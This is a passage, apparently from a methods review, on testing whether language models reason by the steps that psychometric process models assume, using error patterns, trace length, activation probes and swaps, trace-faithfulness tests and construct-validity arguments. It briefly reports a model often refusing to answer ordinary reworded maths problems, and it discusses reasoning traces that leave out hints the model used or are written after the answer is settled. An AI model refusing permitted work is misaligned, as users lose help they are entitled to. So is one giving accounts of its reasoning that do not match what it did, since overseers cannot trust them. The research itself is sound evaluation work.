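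Programs that search for counterexamples also make fewer mistakes, so the larger versions of PaLM 2 might have looked more deliberate just because they were more accurate. Eisape and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the wrong answers, and the larger versions still looked more deliberate. This is a good control, and they could not have run it with accuracy scores alone.

However, any set of answers gets a position in such a space, whether or not mReasoner describes how the respondent produced them. Eisape and colleagues say that their conclusion assumes language models use the same heuristic strategies as people, and that they did not compare mReasoner with other theories. There is some evidence against this assumption, because PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows", even on the 37 syllogisms where that is correct. Giving that answer is one of the two things mReasoner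 does after finding a counterexample. The analysis left out those 37 syllogisms and that answer.

PaLM 2 is long out of date, and the pattern didn't fully carry over even to Llama 2, which struggled with some syllogisms that people find easy. Richardson and colleagues summarise this and other studies from 2021 to 2024, writing that language models largely succeed at syllogisms but fail in human-like ways, such as being swayed by premise order or a problem's content. These successes and errors don't establish that larger language models search for counterexamples.

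### Learning human errors from human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistakes, so they could reproduce human errors without the process that causes them in people. A model might have seen the puzzle before, or have learned that a certain kind of conclusion tends to follow a certain pattern of words. Richardson and colleagues mention that more capable models may train on more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that later training on human feedback may push their reasoning toward the same kinds of errors.

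Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggest that a language model could learn human reasoning errors from text that doesn't contain them. If people use one procedure for good and bad inferences, a model that picks it up from correct examples will make the mistakes too. They gave 61 problems to three generations of GPT. When they asked what follows, the share of predicted fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. When they asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed, GPT-4 agreed on 20% of the problems, hardly more than GPT-3's 18%. One might expect a process that drops alternatives early to affect both kinds of question, though people's answers also depend on which one they get.

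New themes and invented substances make it unlikely that a language model is recalling a particular puzzle, but the model could still have learned the pattern. Two other tests would be more informative.

A researcher could train one small language model on arguments whose conclusions are all valid, and another on the same arguments with common human fallacies mixed in. If only the second model commits the fallacies, it probably learned them from its training data. If the first commits them too, it can't have copied them, though it may have produced them by a different process from the one people use. Eisape and colleagues propose a similar comparison to find out whether training on computer code made PaLM 2 more logical than people.

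Richardson and colleagues gave the 383 problems only to language models, not to people, so "human-like" in their results means "predicted by the theory". Some of the problems are long and odd, and people may not make the predicted mistakes on them. If people don't but language models do, imitation of people is a poor explanation for the models' mistakes. If people make mistakes that the theory doesn't predict, and language models make the same ones, imitation is more likely.

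### The same hard items with different errors

When a model and people find the same items hard, this is much weaker evidence of a shared process than when they make the same errors. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture-naming study. The researchers compared how 88 people with aphasia, a language impairment, after a stroke and LLaVA 1.6, a language model that also accepts images, named the same 175 pictures. They damaged LLaVA by adding random noise to its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

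The damaged LLaVA did poorly on many of the same pictures as the patients, including the stethoscope and the microscope. Its success rates on the pictures correlated with the patients' at about .50, compared with .13 before the damage. The model and the patients also tended to make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for a cat, on the same pictures (.32).

However, the pictures that led patients to make errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", did not reliably lead LLaVA to make them (.11, not significant). Yang and colleagues had predicted this because LLaVA produces written text and has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Knowing about this missing stage in advance makes the result easier to interpret than most comparisons of reasoning, where nobody knows beforehand which steps a language model lacks.

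On hard pictures, patients often produced a word that sounded like the correct one or a non-word close to it, while LLaVA tended to give no answer or something unrecognisable. When failures to respond were excluded, the patients' most frequent type of error never matched LLaVA's.

The contrast was sharpest for long words. The correlation in difficulty between patients and LLaVA rose from .42 for short words to .66 for long ones, while their mix of responses became less similar. Yang and colleagues think that long words give patients more chances to make mistakes when putting the sounds together, a step LLaVA never performs. An evaluator who had only the success rates would have taken the long words as the best evidence that patients and LLaVA fail in the same way.

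## Checking the inferred procedure against internals and written reasoning

Difficulties and wrong answers both come from the end of the process. Psychometricians also collect evidence while people are still working on an item, mainly response times, eye movements and what people say when they think aloud. Carpenter and colleagues used all three on the Raven test. Each has a rough counterpart for language models:

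| People | Language models | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Length of the reasoning trace | A language model can write at length without getting closer to an answer |
| Eye movements | Activations, the numbers a language model computes internally for each token | Eyes fixate on one place at a time, while activations carry many quantities at once, including some the model never uses |
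| Thinking aloud | The reasoning trace itself | A language model reads its own trace as it goes, so the trace can be part of the process, but it can also have little to do with the answer |

### Trace length and human solution time

A language model that answers without writing out its reasoning has no useful response time, because it does about the same computation per token however hard the item is. The nearest substitute is the gap between its scores for the possible answers. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports smaller gaps on items that people answer slowly, even after controlling for whether the answers were correct.

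Researchers can count the tokens in a trace. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave seven kinds of reasoning problem to people and to DeepSeek-R1. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between the time people took and trace length averaged .57 within a kind of problem and was .97 across the seven kinds, though the second figure rests on only seven data points. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both people and language models the least effort, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

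Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the argument assumes a causal link. When they changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. Dujmović also objected that two systems can have similar profiles without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming the algorithms match. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to abductive reasoning, with the same caveat.

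Hu and Wang repeated six of the tasks at three effort settings, and the correlations with human time hardly changed. But the setting hardly changed the length of the traces either, and by their own criterion a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation didn't work.

The arithmetic results come closer to testing steps. When problems were written in digits, carries lengthened both GPT-OSS-120B's traces and people's solution times. Neither effect was significant when problems were written in words. The model and people therefore match on a specific item feature, not just on overall difficulty. However, the effects of carries may be the same size in both formats, even though they were significant in only one. Also, any procedure that writes out the carries would produce longer traces.

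The analogy doesn't hold when we compare attempts at the same item. On the grid puzzles, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found the usual correlation across items, though it was fairly weak (.16 to .30). But people's successful attempts at a given puzzle took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas language models wrote longer traces when they failed. Some people apparently gave up early, while the language models kept going. The pattern was less clear on a relational reasoning task, and Wang had only one attempt per model per item, so the comparison of successful and failed traces is between different models. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also reports, for ten reasoning models, that shorter traces go with higher accuracy within the same question.

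A long trace can therefore mean either many steps or a failed search. An evaluator who uses length as evidence of steps should compare only correct attempts, and preferably count tokens only up to the first candidate answer, because length after that point is a less reliable sign of steps. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), putting a problem after a long unrelated input shortened the part of the trace before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it, which is largely checking, by 36%, even though the problem needed the same steps.

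Trace length doesn't always correlate with the time people take, either. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words instead of reasoning problems, found that o4-mini produced longer traces for items that took people longer, but found no general correspondence across reasoning models.

### Reading activations and changing them

Activations are more direct evidence of a model's computation than token counts, but what an evaluator can conclude depends on whether the researchers only read the activations or also changed them.

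A probe, like those in the lookahead study of addition, only reads activations. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied how language models answer questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities, and it worked much better than a probe for the difference between them.

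A linear probe can recover this ratio even if the language model never calculates it. If the activations contain one number for how the numerals compare and another for how the units compare, the probe can add the two to get the logarithm of the ratio. More generally, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that anything later in the network uses it. The lookahead probes have the same limitation.

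To find out whether a language model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes as predicted. The lookahead study did this by swapping in a carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of swap for single digits without carries. While a language model works on 347 + 231 = 578, the activity of its units-digit neurons is replaced with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons determine the units digit and nothing else, the answer should become 573.

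This prediction is specific, which matters because almost any large disturbance will change an answer somehow. A good intervention study also makes the same kind of change to randomly chosen neurons. If that produces 573 just as often, the effect is not specific to the neurons originally targeted.

### How language models compare quantities

Sasaki and colleagues used both methods to test rival procedures. They asked five base models and two instruction-tuned ones, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, which of two lengths or masses was larger. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model could convert both to the same unit and then compare the numbers. It could instead weigh the much larger number, 110, against the larger unit, the metre.

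Difficulty alone does little to distinguish the two procedures. In one set of comparisons, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other and 75 to 79% when they were within a factor of about 1.6. Either procedure would produce this pattern, because close quantities are where a slightly inaccurate conversion causes errors and also where the numeral and unit cues conflict.

Sasaki and colleagues therefore looked at how strongly each language model preferred one answer, measured by the difference in average log-probability between the two. They wrote each rival account as a set of cues, fitted a regression from the cues to the preference on 20,000 comparisons, and tested it on 5,000 new ones. These are the shares of variance explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths:

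| Cues | All comparisons | Quantities within a factor of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio of the two quantities (the correct rule) | .690 | .022 |
| The two quantities, each on a common scale | .692 | .035 |
| The two numerals and two units, each in coarse steps | .714 | .077 |
| Which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger | .817 | .763 |
| The same two differences, in coarse steps | .836 | .749 |

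The fourth row contains only two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. These cues are identical for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", since the left numeral and the right unit are larger both times. The account therefore predicts the same choice in both comparisons and must get one of them wrong. Yet it explains 76% of the variance near the boundary, where the correct rule explains 2%.

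Part of the gap comes from the regression, though. A linear fit assumes that the preference grows in proportion to the log ratio, but a language model's preference may be just as strong for 5 m over 1 m as for 50 m over 1 m. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the linear regressions with small neural networks, the score for the correct rule alone rose to .865 on all comparisons and .356 near the boundary. The numeral and unit differences still scored higher, at .957 on all comparisons and .736 near the boundary.

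I think pairs with the same unit could also explain some of the remaining gap. The task allows comparisons like "1.1 m or 1.2 m", where the larger numeral is the right answer and no conversion is needed. If a language model is confident about these pairs and unsure about close quantities in different units, the two crude cues would fit its behavior well, even if it converts units whenever it has to.

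The one clear exception is consistent with this. For lengths in mixed metric and imperial units, the two crude cues did worse than the correct rule over all comparisons (.703 against .777), and near the boundary they predicted no better than the average preference would. This set has eight units instead of four, so random pairs share a unit half as often. It also has pairs like yards and metres, where knowing which unit is larger is little help in comparing two lengths. Separate results for pairs with different units would help distinguish these explanations.

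### Swapping the differences

For the intervention, Sasaki and colleagues trained a rotation of the activations so that one block of 512 numbers corresponded to the difference between the numerals and another to the difference between the units, both on a log scale. They then replaced each block with the same block from another comparison.

For example, the correct answer to "110 cm or 1.2 m" is 1.2 m. We can take the numeral difference from "5 m or 500 m", where the left numeral is a hundredth of the right one, and the unit difference from "3 m or 7 mm", where the left unit is a thousand times the right one. Together these make the left quantity ten times the right one, so the language model should now answer 110 cm.

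In a version of the test that used the same comparisons for every account, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time, averaged over three layers. Among the rival accounts, swapping the two quantities on a common scale gave 80.8%, swapping the numeral difference and the two separate units gave 80.5%, and swapping all four components separately gave 77.7%. Untrained random rotations did no better than chance, which was 50%.

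This is evidence that the numeral and unit differences affect the answer, but it doesn't distinguish a heuristic from an exact calculation, because the prediction adds the full numeral difference to the full unit difference, which is the correct rule. For example, someone can compare 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres by dividing 110 by 1.2 to get about 92, which is less than the 100 centimetres in a metre. This method always gives the right answer. The intervention suggests that the language model relies more on comparing numeral with numeral and unit with unit, then combining the results, than on converting each quantity first. The evidence that it combines them crudely comes only from the regressions.

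Sasaki and colleagues write that their methods "do not uniquely identify the LM's computational algorithm" and that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one language model. The procedure may also change when the model writes out its reasoning. When asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B wrote out the conversion to 45.97 mm and then compared the numbers.

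### Heuristics or digit circuits in arithmetic

Researchers disagree about arithmetic in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have no general algorithm for it and rely on a "bag of heuristics". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) explain in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the input or the result, such as a number within a certain range or one that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. For example, given 347 + 231, some neurons might favour answers between 550 and 600 and others answers that end in 8. When enough of these patterns overlap, 578 becomes the strongest candidate.

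Baeumel and colleagues argue for a more structured process, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. The swaps described above worked only some of the time. In Llama 3 8B, they changed addition answers to exactly the predicted number in 68.5% of cases for the hundreds digit, 51% for the units and 33% for the tens. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates ranged from 33.5% for the hundreds in addition to 7.5% for the tens in subtraction.

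The swaps also caused some unintended errors. Swapping the tens neurons in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 57 percentage points. Of those, 23 went to the predicted answer, about 8 to other mixtures of the two sums' digits, and the remaining 26 to numbers that no mixture of those digits would give. Together, the groups included an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer examined.

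The main experiments left out carries. This makes the predictions clear, but it also means that each digit of the answer depends only on its own column. A neuron that responds to 3 + 2 in the hundreds column is then indistinguishable from one that responds to answers in the five hundreds. In the opposing account, neurons of the second kind are heuristics, as are neurons that respond to answers ending in 8. The two accounts may therefore partly describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. A supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B indicated that additions with carries use the same mechanisms.

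Naganna and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same neurons for a calculation written as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. The answer matters to evaluators who want to treat format as incidental. In three small Llama models, they identified the neurons that mattered most in each format and kept those common to all three formats. They then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

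However, the copied activity might contain only the finished answer. The neurons are in the later layers, where probes could already read the answer. Most of the patterns the researchers matched to the shared neurons for addition also concern the result, not the numbers being added. The experiment is good evidence that the three formats share a late stage, but it doesn't establish how the language model got the answer.

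The researchers labelled each shared neuron by the kind of heuristic it seemed to implement. Only 30.6% had exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped well above chance. I am therefore cautious about treating a label as a neuron's fixed role in a procedure.

Even so, Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplications written as code, but only 75% of those written as symbols and 65% of those written as word problems. If the formats share this much machinery, a large gap in difficulty between two versions of an item is weak evidence that a language model solves them by different procedures. The model may just be worse at extracting the numbers from a word problem.

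All these experiments require access to a model's activations, so they cover models with public weights, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its interface usually has only the trace.

### Whether traces reflect the computation

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the language model used to get its answer. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies in which models often failed to mention the hint, and cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer.

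*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares, step by step, when a language model settles on an answer internally with when its written trace reaches that answer. The two agreed only 61.9% of the time. On one logic problem, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had settled on its answer by the first step but kept writing. An evaluator who read that trace as a list of solution steps would be describing text the model wrote after it had settled on the answer. But that timing is estimated from the model's internal state, and an early leaning towards the right answer may not be final.

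The hint tests may also make traces look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that many traces that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, including over half of them in some language models. When given more room to write, language models mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint that the trace never mentions can still affect the answer by changing what the language model writes in the trace. A missing hint is therefore evidence that the trace is incomplete, but the language model may still have used the steps that do appear.

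People also describe their own reasoning imperfectly, and *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (Jessica, 2026) discusses the argument that it is therefore unfair to demand more of language models. For an evaluator, the comparison supports caution about both human and model accounts. Carpenter and colleagues checked what students said against their eye movements and errors.

Errors are also harder to detect by reading a model's trace than by listening to a person think aloud. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 language models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning tended to become incoherent when they got a problem wrong, but the models' traces stayed highly coherent.

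### When a trace is evidence of steps

A trace is better evidence if the answer depends on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses this as two requirements. The trace must contain enough information to determine the answer, and the language model must get the answer from the trace instead of directly from the question.

In the 147 + 255 example, a trace might add the columns from right to left. An evaluator can first ask for the answer without a trace. If the language model is just as accurate, it may not need the written steps. The evaluator can then change a step and let the language model continue from there. For example, where the trace adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, the evaluator changes the carry to 0. If the language model uses the written carry, the middle digit becomes 9 and the answer 392. If it still answers 402, it probably didn't rely on that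 step.

The language model might also have noticed the wrong carry and corrected it, as good reasoning models often do. The evaluator can reduce this problem by removing the original numbers once the trace has recorded the column sums, so that the language model has nothing to check the carry against. Rewording the trace without changing any results is a useful control. If rewording changes the answer as often as a wrong carry does, the language model is reacting to the change in the text rather than to the step.

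*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence report tests of this kind. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) objects that these tests measure only whether traces matter in general, not whether a particular trace is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a detector that judges individual traces from internal states, but it learns from traces labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it depends on how good those labels are. The general result is often enough for testing a process model, because the claim is about how a language model solves a type of item, not about one attempt.

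The tests also work only at the level of detail in the trace. If changing the carry changes the answer to 392, the evaluator has good evidence that the language model adds column by column and uses the carry it wrote down. But this doesn't show how the model worked out that 7 + 5 is 12, because the trace contains no steps for that calculation.

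## Where construct validity breaks down

A process model's features can predict which items are hard even when the respondent does not go through the steps those features represent. It is therefore unsafe to infer the steps from successful predictions, as evaluators who use process models usually do.

### Different procedures, same answers

In the 1970s, psychologists argued over what experiments on mental imagery showed about how people think. In one well-known experiment, people saw a letter such as R at an angle and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer they took. An intuitive explanation is that they rotated a picture in their heads. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, described another procedure that would take just as long. The person stores a list of facts about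 the letter's lines, including the angle of the whole letter, and changes that angle a little at a time until the letter is upright.

Anderson also proved a general result. Suppose that, on one theory, people turn what they see into an internal representation, transform it with an operation $T$, and read off a response with an operation $D$. Now take another format that can hold the same information, and let $f$ be the translation from the first format into the second. A theory that uses the second format can copy the first theory exactly with the operations

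$$T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1} \qquad\qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

The first formula, read from right to left, means translating back into the old format, applying the original operation, and translating forward again. The two theories predict the same response to every item, including untried ones, and the same response times if the translations are fast enough. The copy can be simpler than the formula, since changing a stored angle doesn't require translating anything into a picture.

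The damage to step counts is limited because both accounts of the letter task need more small steps for a larger angle. A difficulty weight for angle is therefore evidence for both, and only the format remains open. But Anderson mentions a similar problem that does concern the steps, which is whether people process things one after another or all at once. A respondent who looks for all the rules in a matrix at once, but less reliably when there are more of them, could find the same items hard as a respondent who looks for them one at a time.

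Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions, partly because rival theories need not have a reversible translation between them. If a picture keeps details that the list leaves out, the two theories will predict different results on items that depend on those details. Anderson didn't think the theorem made theories untestable. When a theory fails, all its equivalents fail too, and he thought no existing theory came close to explaining all the data on imagery.

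Anderson's rivals agree on every possible item, but more often two procedures agree only on the items tried so far. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this with an invented function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Correct sums of numbers below 57 therefore fit both addition and quus. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models and conclude that success on a finite test, even one with unusual items, doesn't establish that a model has learned the rule. An evaluator can rule out quus by asking for 68 + 57, but it's easy to define another function that gives 125 here and differs from addition on an untested item.

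Their experiments show that the problem also occurs in practice. They gave language models a written rule for adding two numbers digit by digit, and asked for the intermediate state after every step, followed by the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but gave a correct sequence of states for only 24 of those 90. An evaluator who scored only the sums would probably have concluded that the model was following the rule. Some of the other 66 answers may contain only a slip in writing down a state, but Qwen3-32B could evidently reach the right sum without executing the written rule correctly.

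Barman and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and they take this as a sign that the language models haven't mastered the rule. But occasional slips would also lower accuracy on longer numbers. Qwen3-32B went from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35. A constant error rate per digit would predict about 48%, and with 100 problems at each length, the gap could easily be chance. Llama-3.1-70B went from 82% to 0%, where the same calculation predicts about 25%, so slips at a constant rate don't fully explain its drop.

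An evaluator should worry if nobody has written down a rival account, because the favoured account then hasn't been tested against an alternative. The best reply to Kripke's argument is that an evaluator doesn't have to exclude every function a philosopher can invent. Nobody has a reason to expect a language model to answer 5 to every large sum, for example. The evaluator only needs to list the rival accounts that someone finds plausible and test the model on items for which the accounts predict different answers.

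If rival process models agree on every item, the evaluator needs evidence about what happens between question and answer. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes this point about computer programs that produce the same outputs. Anderson thought physiological data could in principle settle the imagery debate, but that researchers were unlikely to get them. Researchers can read and change an open-weight language model's activations, but several explanations may still fit the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this problem for small networks trained on toy tasks. It accepts that large language models may differ, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does. If several explanations still fit, the evaluator can claim what they have in common, such as a dependence on the angle of the letter.

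### When exposure or wording makes an item hard

An item may be easy for a language model because the model's training data contained many similar ones. This is a problem for process models because textbooks and websites are likely to contain more two-step problems than six-step ones, so an effect of exposure can look like an effect of the number of steps.

Researchers usually study the effects of exposure and wording by changing the surface details of a known problem. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reviews several sets of word problems altered this way, including GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in grade-school problems. The paper's own method replaces the numbers but keeps the relationships between them.

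Such changes now have little effect on some language models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems from GSM-Symbolic. When it reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions, and 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. About 0.5% must have gone from wrong to right, which suggests that some answers change by chance. Having it write and run code instead made no significant difference.

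*MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tests mathematics problems in several languages, found that changing the names in a problem hardly affected accuracy. Changing the numbers lowered it a lot, especially when the problem also contained irrelevant information, though proprietary models lost less. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of AIME problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell on average by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by far more for open-weight models. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it often refused to answer. If an evaluator scores refusals as errors, the model will appear to have found the problems difficult.

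A small drop in accuracy can matter for a process model, because difficulty estimates depend on errors. If a language model missed 3% of the original problems, a 1.3-point drop in accuracy would increase its errors by more than 40%.

A drop in accuracy after renumbering doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation, because new numbers can add carries or digits that make the item more work to solve. Barman and colleagues asked language models to write a formula for a word problem and then apply it to new numbers in a different setting. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. It solved 181 of the new versions with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with much larger ones. Its formulas captured the structure of the original problems, so the failures probably had more to do with the arithmetic. Similarly, a transformation that scrambles a problem's text adds the step of unscrambling it.

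Two kinds of edit together give a better test than either alone. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses one edit that changes the numbers, and so the answer, and another that rewords the problem without changing the answer. A language model that remembers the original will tend to give the old answer to the renumbered problem, while one that depends on particular wording will tend to fail the reworded problem. To check the edits, the researchers gave both versions to Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its answers to the renumbered problems typically matched its answers to the originals less than 10% of the time, so the renumbering had usually changed the answer. Evaluators need to record the wrong answers to use this test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) similarly makes graded changes to 100 grade-school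 problems and measures how language models fail as well as how often.

Comparing scores on different items provides much weaker evidence. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), four language models averaged 62% on English questions and 48% on questions in Indian languages. The two sets came from different benchmarks, which may differ in subject and difficulty, so the paper doesn't attribute the gap to language.

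None of these comparisons directly tests whether exposure is responsible for an effect of steps. To find out, an evaluator can estimate the effect separately for published items and fresh ones. Here is an invented example:

| | Accuracy with two steps | Accuracy with six steps | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 95% | 80% | 1.56 |
| Fresh items with the same structure | 85% | 80% | 0.35 |

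Overall accuracy falls by only five points, but the apparent effect of steps shrinks by more than three quarters. The language model had probably seen many of the published two-step items. If the gap had stayed at 1.56, memory of particular items would not explain it well.

Fresh items don't remove the effect of training a model more on one type of problem than another. Studying that effect requires knowing what was in the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares how well two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, predict the same sentence. Their training data contain the sentence different numbers of times, so if exposure matters, the family trained on it more often should predict it better. Because the sentence is the same, the effects of its length and topic largely cancel out.

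One family may still be better at a whole kind of text. If OLMo-2 is better at Melville in general, and its data also contain more Melville, a comparison across books will make this advantage look like an effect of exposure. The paper therefore doesn't count differences between books as evidence. An evaluator could apply the same design to test items by comparing two families' success on each item, within one type of problem. An evaluator could also train a small language model on equal numbers of problems at every step count. If the model still does worse on problems with more steps, unequal amounts of training data aren't the cause.

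### Human limits that a language model may not share

In the process model for the Raven test, extra rules make an item harder partly because people have to remember the rules they have already found. A language model that writes a reasoning trace can reread the rules it has found. Without a trace, it has to carry them in its activations, and nobody knows whether this is limited in the way human memory is. The number of rules may therefore predict errors in both people and language models, but for different reasons.

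*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) provides evidence that an item can lose its meaning in this way. Zhang and Ma gave language models detailed information about real people, asked the models to answer further questions as those people would, and compared the responses with the people's own answers. They assessed construct representation and nomothetic span separately.

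One study of language models took some of its questions from classic experiments on biased judgement. In one experiment, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate how many African countries there are, and their estimates are usually pulled towards that number. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92.95% of the time. They didn't need to estimate, so the arbitrary number had almost nothing to influence. The question still yields a score, but the score doesn't measure the process the question was written to test.

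In another task, respondents repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will occur, when one is more likely than the other. The best strategy is to choose the more likely outcome every time. All the language models did so, compared with 30% of people. The language models showed between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma tried to reproduce.

Across 17 tasks, the simulated answers matched real people's answers with an overall accuracy of 68 to 72%. But the correlations between real and simulated answers to single questions were mostly below .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. This can happen when a simulated respondent gives the typical answer to each question, which is often right but doesn't track how people differ.

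On the personality questionnaires, some language models reproduced the usual grouping of questions into five traits, but no comparison with people showed metric invariance, which requires each question to be equally strongly related to its trait in both groups. Without metric invariance, the same score can mean different things for a person and a language model.

These language models had to imitate people, so their failures don't show how they reason when they aren't imitating anyone. Few of the tasks tested reasoning, either. The question about African countries is still a good warning, because a language model can recall the answer and skip a step that most people need.

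An evaluator can test a human construct by trying to relieve the supposed limit. If extra rules are hard because the respondent has to remember the earlier ones, a written list of the rules found so far should reduce the difficulty that each extra rule adds. A list of irrelevant sentences of the same length is a suitable control. If the real list helps no more than the irrelevant one, the weight for rules probably reflects something else, such as the number of figures.

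Researchers disagree about how much to borrow from theories of human ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues against importing them whole, because people and language models differ too much. He describes an earlier study in which researchers tried to sort leaderboard tasks using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human abilities. They could not get an acceptable fit and settled for two broad factors.

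In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends starting with the same theory because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" as they would for a person. The technical meaning should therefore begin there, even if research later shows that reasoning relates differently to other abilities in language models. This is a fair defence of starting from human constructs. An evaluator using a process model can avoid much of the dispute by testing each feature borrowed from human reasoning separately, since a language model can have trouble keeping track of intermediate results without having a human working memory.

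### Differences between language models and the process within one

Most psychometric scales describe differences between respondents, but a relationship found across respondents needn't hold within any one of them. For example, skilled typists type faster than beginners and often make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), the psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that this limits what an ability score can explain. He uses the example of John, whose general intelligence score is 1 on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If scores follow a normal distribution, this means only that 84% of people score lower. We could reduce John's score to 0 by making him less intelligent or by raising everyone else's intelligence. The two changes are equivalent in the statistical model, so the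 score isn't a fact about John by himself.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause of differences in a population must also be a cause within at least some individuals. If intelligence causes differences in test scores, changing John's intelligence should change his score. Borsboom finds this a plausible way to think about intelligence but denies that the statistical model requires it, since John's score can change without any change in John. He also finds a purely between-person reading unsatisfying because much of psychology depends on claims about what happens inside people, though such claims need separate evidence.

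The same caution applies to a scale fitted across language models. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and that factor was closely related to the number of parameters ($R^2$ = .47). Size can help explain why one model does better than another, but it doesn't change while a model solves an item, so it can't be one of the steps in solving it.

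John's problem also arises when the average language model defines the zero point of a scale, because an unchanged model's measured ability then falls whenever better models join the leaderboard. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population, because they change quickly and companies may release only those that do well in internal tests.

Step weights are easier to defend than ability scores because the same language model answers both the easy and the hard items. An evaluator can also compare the weights pooled across models with those estimated for a single model.

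Agreement between language models on single answers is harder to interpret. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the correlation between which questions two language models got right was only .40 to .52. The paper treats this as high enough to use the other models' answers as a rough measure of difficulty. Random errors alone could explain correlations this low, as with the raw disagreements on BIG-Bench Hard. Asking each question several times would show whether they do.

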